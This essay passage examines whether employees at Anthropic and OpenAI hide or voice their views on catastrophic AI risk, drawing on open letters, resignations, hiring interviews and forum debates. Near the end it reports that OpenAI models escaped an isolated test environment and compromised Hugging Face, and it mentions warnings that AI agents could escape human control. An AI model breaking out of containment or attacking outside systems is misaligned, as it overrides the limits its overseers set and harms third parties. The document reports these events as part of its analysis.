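John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A thousand engineers may each privately want the option to slow down, but none can rely on the others until they see that the others want it too. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, made the same point about people in China, the United States and the different labs.

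The letter amounts to a plan for ending pluralistic ignorance. Before 28 July, a worried OpenAI employee had to guess how many colleagues shared her fears, but afterwards she could read the names of more than 270 of them. The letter therefore changed the climate of opinion that it might otherwise be used to measure.

The number of signatures grew by about 17% in the five days after publication. This modest increase suggests that few worried people had stayed silent only because they felt alone, since they would have signed once they saw that others had. This evidence is weak, though, because employees had been passing the letter around beforehand, and the most eager had probably already seen who else was signing.

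The effect on sceptics could be the opposite. An Anthropic employee who thinks the danger is small now sees more than 500 colleagues on a public list, and may conclude that nearly everyone disagrees with him. The list contains a tenth of the company, and many of the rest might share his view, but he can't see how many do.

### No letter for sceptics

An employee who thought catastrophic risk was negligible could respond to "Pacing the Frontier" only by not signing, which looked the same as being away. Critics outside the labs argued, according to The Next Web, that China would not wait for American companies, that the companies could stop on their own, and that big labs support regulation to keep competitors out. Employees who agreed with any of these objections had no opposing letter to sign.

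*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published four days earlier, defends models that anyone can download and warns that relying on a few closed ones concentrates risk. Willison notes that its 235 signatories were companies, so it doesn't record employees' opinions. It is also not really a counter-letter, because it isn't about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI both signed it and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier".

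The lack of a sceptics' letter could mean that sceptics are keeping quiet, since anyone who proposed one at a safety-branded lab would have to reveal their opinion to colleagues before knowing whether any agreed. It could also be because people who see no emergency have nothing urgent to ask of the government, and no nonprofit seems to have offered to collect their signatures. Those explanations would also apply at Meta, where the chief executive's remarks suggest that the leadership would have welcomed such a letter.

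The closest equivalent to the 37 employees who defied their companies over SB 1047 would be a group at Anthropic publicly arguing that the bill was unnecessary because the danger was exaggerated. Anyone there who held that view in 2024 could also have written to the governor. No such letter seems to have appeared, but without knowing how many employees held the view, we can't tell whether anyone kept it to themselves.

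## Accounts from inside Anthropic

Anthropic is the large developer where most staff are most likely to worry about AI risk, so unspoken doubt about that risk should be easiest to find there. Journalists have interviewed its staff since 2023, and several employees have posted their opinions online or resigned publicly. They are a small, self-selected group, but some describe what their colleagues say in private.

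### Dread and calm in 2023

In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023), a columnist for The New York Times, describes the weeks he spent at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The company then had about 160 employees and was preparing to release its chatbot Claude 2. Not every conversation was about extinction, but Roose found that dread was a dominant theme, where he had thought he might hear about AI tutors and cures for diseases. One employee told him he often had trouble falling asleep because he worried so much about AI. Over lunch, another estimated a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade.

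Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, was the least worried person Roose met. Mann expected language models to do far more good than harm and said he was "actually not too concerned". His calm struck Roose as out of place at first. After more time at the company, Roose found that many staff had similar views. They worried obsessively about what would happen if powerful systems arrived before anyone solved alignment, the problem of making AI obey human values, but they also believed it could be solved.

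Anthropic's optimists don't seem to have been afraid to speak. Mann voiced his optimism to a national newspaper under his own name, and the others evidently didn't hide theirs from Roose. Worry may be more prominent in Roose's account because visitors hear about it first. An employee who puts the risk at 20% over lunch gets into the article, and a colleague who would have said 2% probably doesn't. Staff also had a reason to show a reporter their fears, since Roose notes that the company's obsession with safety had helped its image and its executives' influence with regulators.

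However, a new employee might form the same first impression as Roose. If it took him weeks to notice how common optimism was, then in her first weeks she could overestimate how worried everyone else is and might keep her own doubts to herself. Roose doesn't report asking anyone about this.

Mann is also an unusual example of an unworried employee, because his history makes it hard to accuse him of indifference to safety. He left OpenAI with Anthropic's other founders, and El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* quotes his later explanation that they felt safety was not the priority there when it mattered. A junior engineer who expressed the same lack of worry in a meeting would not have that history to protect her.

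### Why sceptical recruits became worried

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Roose that the gloom was not intentional. He said that many people had joined thinking that AI was important but were very sceptical about the long-term dangers. They became concerned when they found that the systems were much more capable than they had expected, and improving faster.

Kaplan's account is useful testimony that sceptics did join the company in its early years. He attributes what happened next to persuasion, which is plausible because staff see evidence that outsiders don't, including unreleased models. But he would probably have noticed something similar if the recruits had started to copy their colleagues, or if the unconvinced ones had left. A recruit who still thought the danger was overblown might also be reluctant to tell the chief scientist.

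| What happened to the sceptics | What those still there would say anonymously | What those who left would say |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence persuaded them | They are worried | They are still worried |
| They copied their colleagues' words | They are sceptical | They are openly sceptical |
| They absorbed their colleagues' beliefs | They are worried | Their worry fades in a less worried workplace |
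| The unconvinced ones quit | They are worried | They are still sceptical |

Only the second row describes people hiding an opinion. In the third, colleagues have changed what the recruits believe. This could be troubling for other reasons, but the recruits have no doubts left to voice.

A comparison with OpenAI is some evidence that persuasion isn't the whole explanation. Researchers there also work with very capable systems before the public sees them. But Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies before leaving Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well. If he is right, seeing powerful systems up close is not enough to produce Anthropic's level of worry.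 The remaining difference could come from colleagues' influence or from the kind of people who apply to each company.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote after Coxon's resignation that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people may have seen more of the evidence. They may also have spent longer among worried colleagues, or have joined when the company was small and attracted mainly people who feared AI.

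Whatever the cause, such a pattern would make worry seem more common than it is, because people hear more from senior colleagues. Suppose 80% of the most senior fifth of a lab's staff are worried, along with 50% of everyone else. Overall, 56% of staff are worried. But if the senior fifth do half of the talking about risk, 65% of what a listener hears comes from worried people, even though nobody is holding back. The unworried would also be mostly junior staff, who have the most reason to care what their managers think.

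### Between dismissal and despair

By July 2026 Anthropic had about 35 times as many employees as when Roose visited, so the mood he noticed in the cafeteria may now be found on only some teams.

Anthropic's official position is that AI is very dangerous but that there is reason for hope. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told readers in his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" to avoid "doomerism". Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that he wrote in another essay, published in September, that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of models". A company spokesperson said the same month that AI would bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks. People who think the danger is imaginary, or that a catastrophe is almost certain whatever Anthropic does, disagree with this position.

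Staff can evidently express very pessimistic views without leaving the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, replied publicly to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that he also said the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low.

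Despair may be rare at Anthropic because people who think nothing can be done have little motive to work on the problem. If so, Amodei's warning against doomerism may have had no effect on what staff say. Showing that it did would require finding employees who privately consider the situation hopeless but say they are only concerned.

It is harder to assess whether people at Anthropic keep dismissive views of the danger to themselves. None of the accounts described here comes from someone who worked there, thought the danger was exaggerated, and can say whether they told their colleagues. Even Mann, whose remarks are three years old, was hardly dismissive, since he was proud of the safeguards the company had built. Jeremy Hadfield's comment on the July letter was not dismissive either.

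Reporters would probably cover worried employees more than unworried ones, even if both were equally willing to talk. Coxon's resignation drew more than 100 million views within days. An engineer who resigned because he thought his colleagues worried too much might struggle to interest a reporter.

### Screening for the mission

Every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reports that the interview includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about giving up revenue for safety. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't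 fully script them.

A person on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, claimed to have told an interviewer that they would not be happy if the company's stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they wrote. Nobody can verify the post, and an interviewer can dislike an answer without rejecting the candidate for it.

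The question is about motives, so it doesn't directly test beliefs about the risk. Whether someone passes could depend more on how much they want to get rich than on how much they fear the danger. But sceptics probably find it harder to answer. They think the danger is small, so to them, abandoning the company's work for safety reasons would destroy a useful business for nothing, and saying so might sound like greed.

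Even strict screening would leave some sceptics. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants are sceptical, and 40% of them pass the interview, compared with 80% of the rest. Anthropic would hire 12 sceptics and 56 others, so sceptics would make up about 18% of new staff. Some of the 12 might have passed by sounding more worried than they were, and they could find it embarrassing to correct that impression now that the interviewer is a colleague.

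The interview also makes devotion to the mission look almost universal, because employees know that all their colleagues passed it. But Bloomberg found, according to Axios, that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews with engineers from top AI companies. If most employees had rehearsed the right answer, the company could easily develop pluralistic ignorance, with each person believing that the others' answers were more sincere than their own.

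Anthropic's leadership doesn't seem to assume that the screening works. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Two former employees said that the question about money was not originally part of the process, and posts on Blind suggest that candidates were getting it by 2025. Perhaps the company added it because faster growth and a higher valuation were attracting people who cared less about the mission. Many of these people probably have no strong view about catastrophe, rather than a sceptical one. At a lab where others discuss the end of the world, admitting this might be almost as awkward as admitting doubt.

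### What Coxon's colleagues were already saying

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, so he spent most of those three years at OpenAI. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

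He also wrote in his posts that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he later told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", and expected the next year or two to decide humanity's fate.

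Coxon had little reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, which critics often suspect AI companies do to make their products look powerful. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left before any of his shares vested, so he would gain nothing from a higher valuation. This makes his motives more credible, but we still don't know how well he could judge the private opinions of thousands of people after four months.

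Several current employees, including Hubinger and Marks, supported Coxon publicly. The safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anna Wang, who works on the safety of advanced AI, wrote that many people at Anthropic wanted to slow down and make a plan. Drake Thomas wrote that things were moving too fast and that he respected Coxon's choice. Adnkronos' *"Una montatura": Musk commenta l'allerta dei ricercatori Anthropic su rischio estinzione umana*, an Italian summary of reporting by The Guardian, adds that staff said many colleagues shared their fears but had not said so publicly.

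Private messages better show what people said before the resignation. Isaac and Conger describe a group chat among Anthropic workers that The New York Times saw. One worker wrote about Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he had taken the group chat public, and that this was good.

So at least some worried staff had been talking freely to each other and much more cautiously to everyone else. Supporters of the local-majority position would expect this for risk concern at a safety-branded lab. Supporters of the hidden-concern position can fairly reply that the public was still getting a softened version of what insiders believed. Both could be true, because an employee who is in the majority in her group chat may feel badly outnumbered when she talks to a journalist. Lichtenberg notes that for years people in politics mostly could not safely warn of extinction.

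The chat is weaker evidence about the whole company. "We" might mean a dozen friends, and there is no way to tell how they came to be in the chat. Nearly all the colleagues who backed Coxon by name work on safety, so they don't represent the whole staff either. A member of the chat who wasn't worried would have had to object while others were celebrating, and might well have said nothing.

Public agreement can also spread because it is visible. Lichtenberg applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, but it can also make agreement look far wider than it is. Some of Coxon's colleagues may have been waiting for someone else to go first, while others may have felt more certain once everyone was talking about it, and readers can't tell which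 from their posts.

Adnkronos reports that Elon Musk and others dismissed the alarm as a psychological operation. Their dismissal may have made it harder for unworried staff to speak up. An Anthropic engineer who posted that Coxon was exaggerating would have appeared to side with people accusing her colleagues of lying.

### Criticism of the company

Current staff gave much clearer support to Coxon's claim that people building AI fear extinction than to his claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger said the company was trying its best. Marks, writing about developers in general, blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Benton may have meant "broadly accurate" to include the accusation of irresponsibility, but none of the quoted replies repeats it.

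They may have disagreed with him. Coxon himself told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, as Mint also reports, though he worried about what it might do as the pressure grew. But employees also had a financial reason to avoid criticising the company. Anthropic was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. An employee with a large stake could say that AI might kill everyone, because the company itself had more or less said so, but accusing Anthropic of recklessness a month before the sale might reduce the value of that stake.

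Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but El Observador notes that he gave no concrete examples. The newspaper lists twelve departures with public warnings, two from Anthropic (Sharma and Coxon) and ten from OpenAI, counting the exit of Anthropic's founders as one. Anthropic may have done less to provoke its staff, but its employees could also be more loyal, or more reluctant to damage the lab they consider the least bad.

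Outsiders have argued that Anthropic's technical staff don't voice their doubts about its political work because they don't feel qualified to judge it. In an online discussion from the time of SB 1047, the California AI bill, one commenter described researchers who were disappointed with the company's approach to regulation but told themselves that policy was complicated and they weren't experts. Another said that a surprising number of people in AI policy had told them Anthropic's policy work was mostly unhelpful, yet employees kept deferring to its policy team.

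A former employee partly supported this in the same discussion. He had been surprised and somewhat sad that Amodei and the company's policy chief, Jack Clark, seemed to think it was too early to regulate. He thought it entirely plausible that Anthropic was doing more harm than good. But he had little confidence in his opinion because policy was not his field, and he expected the company to support more of the policies he liked than any other lab would.

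This kind of deference could keep critics quiet even if they did not fear isolation. A researcher might know that half her team shares her doubts and still say nothing, because they all assume that the policy team knows better. Publishing a poll of the researchers' opinions would help little, since none of them would count as an expert. They would need more information about what the policy team was doing, and critics said this was hard to get.

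The argument resumed after someone accused Anthropic's leaders, in a later post, of quietly abandoning safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which discusses Anthropic's ethics and strategy, includes a summary of that post. One reader restated the argument in terms the post's author rejected. She suggested that employees probably hear a convincing internal explanation for each incident, and would hear one whether or not the leadership was still pursuing its mission.

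One person writing from an employee's point of view thought it extremely implausible that the leaders were deceiving their staff, because so many people at Anthropic were the sort who had quit OpenAI over such conduct. This person thought that ordinary failures, such as biased judgement, self-serving explanations or decisions by less committed staff, were much more likely, and wanted outside critics to help find them. Another commenter trusted the current leadership but wanted binding limits on shareholders' influence in case that changed.

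These replies show that people sympathetic to the company can discuss its faults in public. They don't show how staff at Anthropic would react to an accusation of bad faith. If many employees really would quit in protest, the fact that they have stayed could reassure everyone else that nothing is seriously wrong. But they might be drawing the same reassurance from each other.

### Wanting everyone to stop

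Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed its models could end humanity should stop building more advanced ones. Amodei replied that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. He also argued that researchers need powerful models to study their dangers. An employee who agrees with Liang therefore rejects the founders' reasons for building the company, even if she shares their fears.

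Coxon came close to this view. He called for labs to coordinate and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and then published a plan to keep building. Paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone is therefore on the same side as the chief executive, unless they also say that the company should stop.

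More people seem to have said something like this after Coxon left. Six people told Isaac and Conger that some AI workers had begun urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. According to Isaac and Conger, the resignation emboldened these workers, much as the theory would predict when a hidden opinion suddenly becomes visible. But that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had also revealed that their models had broken into real computer systems, so some workers may have only recently come to want a pause. Isaac and Conger don't say how many of these workers were at Anthropic.

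International Business Times Australia reports that Coxon at first decided only to quit, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore", and later concluded that announcing it could be useful. Others may have quit for the same reason without saying so publicly. Their departures would leave fewer people at Anthropic who want everyone to stop, and those who remained would have no way of knowing that their former colleagues had agreed with them.

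## Accounts from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's prevailing view of AI risk seems to have changed more than once, so it is possible to follow one opinion within a single company as the majority view changed. The opinion that powerful AI is too dangerous to rush was probably common at OpenAI in the early years and rarer as the company grew. By September 2026, the chief scientist was publishing a version of it. Comparisons between these periods are far from clean because the staff, the technology and the money at stake also changed.

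### How the majority moved

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in June 2024 that OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit because they feared AI could threaten humanity's existence. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, told The Blaze that lots of people at AI companies, "especially early on", thought AI might be the best thing that ever happened or might kill everyone. His account is a critic's recollection, but it fits OpenAI's charter.

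When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members, not counting interpretability researchers. A defender of OpenAI later pointed out that none of the seven was working at Anthropic and four were still at OpenAI. A critic replied that the count was accurate but misleading, because many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety worked in other roles.

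The critic's point matters more than the count for what people say at work. If an alignment team keeps its members, most people in its meetings are still worried. An engineering team may have only one worried member, and when she leaves, her teammates may never hear the argument from a colleague again.

Platformer reports that OpenAI put a premium on speed after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year investors valued the company at $90 billion. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, which he did within days. Many of them owned equity that could be worth millions if he returned, so the threat is weak evidence of their views on AI risk. But anyone who sided with the board could see that they were badly outnumbered.

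The episode may also have made employees who worried about safety look disloyal. Platformer attributes the firing to governance, but some people saw it as an attempted coup by those who cared about safety. That would have given the dispute the moral element that Noelle-Neumann thought a spiral of silence requires. After November 2023, an OpenAI employee who wanted to slow down could reasonably have feared that colleagues would associate her with the people who had nearly destroyed the company.

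Hiring probably changed the majority more than any resignation did. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had roughly doubled every year he had been there. If a company doubles every year and nobody leaves, only one employee in eight was there three years earlier. Gao added that recruits from Google and Amazon had formed "little googletowns and amazontowns" with their own cultures, so a worried employee's experience may have depended heavily on which one she joined.

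### What a departure changes

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company in May 2024. They led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the AGI safety staff had shrunk from about 30 to 16, and that people who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized".

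Some of this was ordinary turnover. One blogger used a chatbot to check a list of OpenAI's safety staff and found that 70% had left. A reader did the same for capabilities staff and found that 60% had left. A chatbot's findings are weak evidence, but the share of safety researchers who left means little without the same figure for other staff.

Resignations can change the views people hear at a lab more than the views its staff hold. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 employees are worried, and 20 of the worried and 30 of the others talk openly about risk. Then 40% of the speakers are worried, the same share as among all staff. If ten of the outspoken worried employees resign, a third of the remaining staff are worried, but only a quarter of the speakers are. If the lab then hires 90 people, ten of them worried, it has 40 worried employees again, but they are now 22% of the staff.

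A public resignation can also make it easier for worried colleagues to speak up for a while. Leike's statement showed them that the head of a major team agreed with them. Kokotajlo said it had slowly become clear "to many of us" that OpenAI would not behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, so some of those who left had evidently discussed their concerns beforehand. But people who resign can no longer support their colleagues in internal meetings.

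OpenAI had fired another member of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the month before, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had earlier given him an official warning for sharing a memo about the company's security with the board, and that it asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before firing him. Gao called the circumstances complicated and said OpenAI otherwise did not really fire people for caring about existential risk. Colleagues who knew few of the details could still have taken the firing as a warning.

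Non-disparagement terms and internal review, as well as social pressure, kept OpenAI staff quiet in public. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the process influenced which projects people were willing to take on. A researcher who avoids a project for this reason leaves no rejected draft, so outsiders and most of her colleagues would not know that she had held anything back.

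### Speaking out while employed

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Ishual and Bagiński wrote that many people who joined AI labs to make them safer think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and would prefer a ban on AGI. They urged these people to say so publicly.

Gao answered that he had already been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about his views. He repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad" and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it, but he did not call for a ban.

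A colleague replied that he opposed a ban or a pause but supported Gao in speaking his mind, and that labs should have a culture in which employees feel free to discuss such things. The colleague was probably Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's alignment team, since he mentioned plans to review the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Barak published what he called a "non-review" of it on 28 September 2025. A reply like this makes it easier to speak up, because it shows that a colleague can disagree with an opinion without disapproving of the person who holds it.

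Another person at OpenAI commented that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the chance it would kill or disempower people in the next few decades was "tiny". This person felt good about accelerating OpenAI's work and opposed a pause, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Posting this on a forum where many readers fear extinction took more nerve than Gao's comment did.

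OpenAI staff openly took at least three positions under a single post. But they were writing for the forum's readers, and could have been much more or less candid with their own teams.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought public statements were the wrong method. He did not believe a ban was politically possible, and expected that public calls for one would go unnoticed or annoy people he wanted to influence inside the lab. For anyone trying to change a lab's culture, he recommended circulating an internal memo as widely as possible, or posting about alarming AI behaviour in popular company channels. He pointed out that most safety researchers have no public profile, so colleagues who work on capabilities don't track whether they have spoken out, though they do read the company's chat.

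Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, agreed that speaking up internally was probably even better for a little-known researcher. But he worried that people who hear cheerful interviews with safety researchers conclude that the scientists have things under control. He thought a dozen respected people at one lab could make it easier for everyone there to say that the race should stop. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees would publicly call for everyone, including their own lab, to shut down. More than a thousand employees signed a letter in 2026, but they asked for much less, so it does not prove him wrong.

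A memo can correct pluralistic ignorance inside a company even if no outsider hears of it. A public statement can reach worried people at several labs at once, including those with no worried teammates, but its author risks angering managers who dislike bad publicity.

A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind said in the discussion that he had once shared Nanda's view but now sided with Soares. He had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly while at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, though in hindsight he often could not name anything concrete worth fearing. Even when he hardly minded whether he left OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him. He had come to think that few people act on their own beliefs about such risks and that nearly everyone watches what everyone else is watching.

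His account is close to Noelle-Neumann's theory. If he had mainly feared losing his job, the fear should have faded once he no longer cared much about keeping the job. But he was describing his own feelings, sometimes years later, and the fear was about talking in public.

### Responsible employees and irresponsible companies

A company can behave recklessly without silencing anyone. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovarik imagines a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. He argues that a company considering only its finances should take the gamble, because the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. He explains how it might do so even if every employee were a decent person.

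He lists selective hiring as one mechanism. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only those who put it below 8% take jobs at the company, its employees will put the risk at 4% on average. Even if they all state their honest opinions, the average estimate voiced inside the company will be less than half the true risk.

Under two of Kovarik's other mechanisms, worried employees can remain at the company. An employee may keep her opinion to herself if she would lose her job for objecting and expects a more compliant replacement, since she may see no point in objecting unless her colleagues join in. A company might also separate three teams that each know only one of the three facts needed to recognise a danger, which leaves nobody with enough information to form an opinion.

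Kovarik offers these as possibilities and does not claim to know how much each matters. One reader objected that employees may want their company to survive because they expect it to use its power better than its competitors would. Such employees could sincerely accept a risky project without being fooled or frightened into it.

Gao, who worked at OpenAI when he replied, guessed that selective hiring was "very real". He wrote that many people who feared extinction refused to join, and that those who cared a lot often left because of the stress. He thought the vast majority of employees did not take existential risk from AGI seriously, and that perhaps a majority didn't take AGI itself seriously. He saw little sign that keeping teams apart explained who was worried.

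Another reader was astonished that people who worked together every day could disagree so widely, and asked whether a taboo kept them from discussing it. Gao said no taboo was needed to explain it. He argued that most people treat their job as a job, and that the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones. If he is right, much of the silence about extinction at OpenAI came from people who had no strong opinion on it, which neither the hidden-concern position nor the local-majority position explains.

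The reader replied that OpenAI had not started out that way. If worried people stay away and those already there feel sidelined and leave, the reader argued, the obvious interpretation is that the company "actively filtered against people with strong views on safety". Gao's account doesn't show that the filtering was active, since people who refuse to apply filter themselves out. Either way, OpenAI would have ended up with fewer worried employees, and those who remained would have had good reason to feel outnumbered.

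Gao also wrote that alignment work got a large boost at OpenAI if its advocates could argue that it would improve models' abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher motivated by fear of extinction therefore had reason to talk about product quality instead. She might get the work done, but colleagues who heard only the commercial argument would not learn why she wanted to do it.

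He was only guessing what his colleagues believed, and he did so when GPT-5 was apparently OpenAI's main model, before the events of 2026. A worried researcher could underestimate how many colleagues share her fears if they all describe their work in commercial terms.

### Mixed signals in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Axios (2026) reported this alongside a wave of warnings from AI companies. One OpenAI researcher had left that week over ethical concerns, and Hieu Pham, who still worked there, posted that he could "finally feel the existential threat" from AI.

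An employee trying to work out what her colleagues thought would have seen conflicting signs. Closing the team suggested that the leadership cared less about its work, or at least no longer wanted a separate group for it. But another employee had announced an existential fear under his own name, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic had just publicly done much the same.

Fortune (2026) reports that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models. Two years earlier, Platformer had complained that the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter offered "high-level hand-wringing" and few specifics. After the break-in, employees who wanted more caution could cite a concrete example involving OpenAI's own systems, which is easier to raise in a meeting than the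 risk of human extinction.

Barak has written that safety staff at OpenAI do not feel at all disempowered and that people "across all teams" have heard the "warning shots" loud and clear. His comment is undated and may predate the break-in. He declined to defend the claim, saying he did not expect outsiders to take the company's word for it. He also belongs to a safety team, so someone on a product team would be a better witness to whether product teams had heard the warnings.

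OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026. In it, he recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up models that reason. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to absorb the prospect of machines much smarter than people within their lifetimes and wondering how to alert others. By 2026 he expected AI to play a growing part in its own development, and he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

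In a passage of the essay quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI. He does not argue for stopping, but he adds that this reason must not excuse recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. An employee could quote him to support slowing down or to defend the next training run.

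### More common, or safer to say?

The table follows roughly the same worry through five OpenAI employees.

| When | Who | Leaving or staying | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, team leader | Leaving | Safety had taken a back seat to products |
| January 2025 | Steven Adler, safety lead | Leaving | No lab had solved alignment, and racing made a timely solution less likely |
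| 2025 | Leo Gao, alignment researcher | Staying | Racing to superintelligence before it was safe seemed really bad |
| February 2026 | Hieu Pham, employee | Staying | He finally felt an existential threat |
| September 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | Staying | No lab could responsibly scale at top speed for much longer |

Adler announced his departure in a post that called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble", according to Fortune (2025). Twenty months later Pachocki, the chief scientist, said something very similar about the state of alignment and kept his job, as would be expected given his position. People who were leaving expressed this opinion first and people who stayed expressed it later, which suggests that it became safer to voice.

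Five prominent examples can't establish a trend, though. Gao was outspoken well before 2026, and 15 OpenAI employees publicly contradicted the company over SB 1047 in 2024. Adler may have voiced the same fears internally for years and attracted attention only when he left.

Other evidence suggests that concern itself spread. Taken literally, Pham's "finally" describes a change of mind rather than a view he had been hiding. The break-in could have persuaded people who had thought such behaviour was years away. Pachocki's account is evidence against this, since he traces his unease to 2023, when OpenAI was rushing out products. But he may have been sobered by the prospect of superhuman machines then and concluded only much later that labs must slow down.

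The order of events makes it unlikely that everyone was waiting for permission. Pham wrote his post seven months before Pachocki's essay, in the week news broke of the mission alignment team's closure. Heads of labs had also said for years that AI could cause human extinction. But in 2026, senior people at OpenAI began to say that the pace was a problem, which comes much closer to criticising the company.

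About 3% of OpenAI staff signed the July letter, a rate compatible even with Gao's guess that the vast majority did not take the risk seriously. The number of signatures therefore can't show whether staff became more concerned or more willing to voice concerns they already had. Testing this would require comparing anonymous opinions from before and after 2026. If private concern stayed level while more people spoke, speaking became safer. If private concern rose as much as speech did, it could explain the increase without assuming that anyone had been hiding their views.

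### Where the unworried stand

If worry is spreading at OpenAI, the local-majority position predicts that unworried staff will start keeping their views to themselves. They might do this even while they are still the majority, if they think their view is losing support. In February, Axios wrote that most people at the AI companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm to society, but did not explain how it knew.

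In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go. Its examples were Pachocki's essay and one by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that self-supporting AI agents could escape human control. Both men were worried, and the article quotes no employee who thought the alarm excessive. Such employees may have grown cautious about speaking, but it may also be that no reporter asked them, or that they saw no need to publish an essay saying things were fine.

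Optimists at OpenAI still had plenty of official support. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, the company announced that it had built an automated research intern. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. An employee could repeat that news enthusiastically in any meeting, but it would be riskier to add that the chief scientist was exaggerating the danger.

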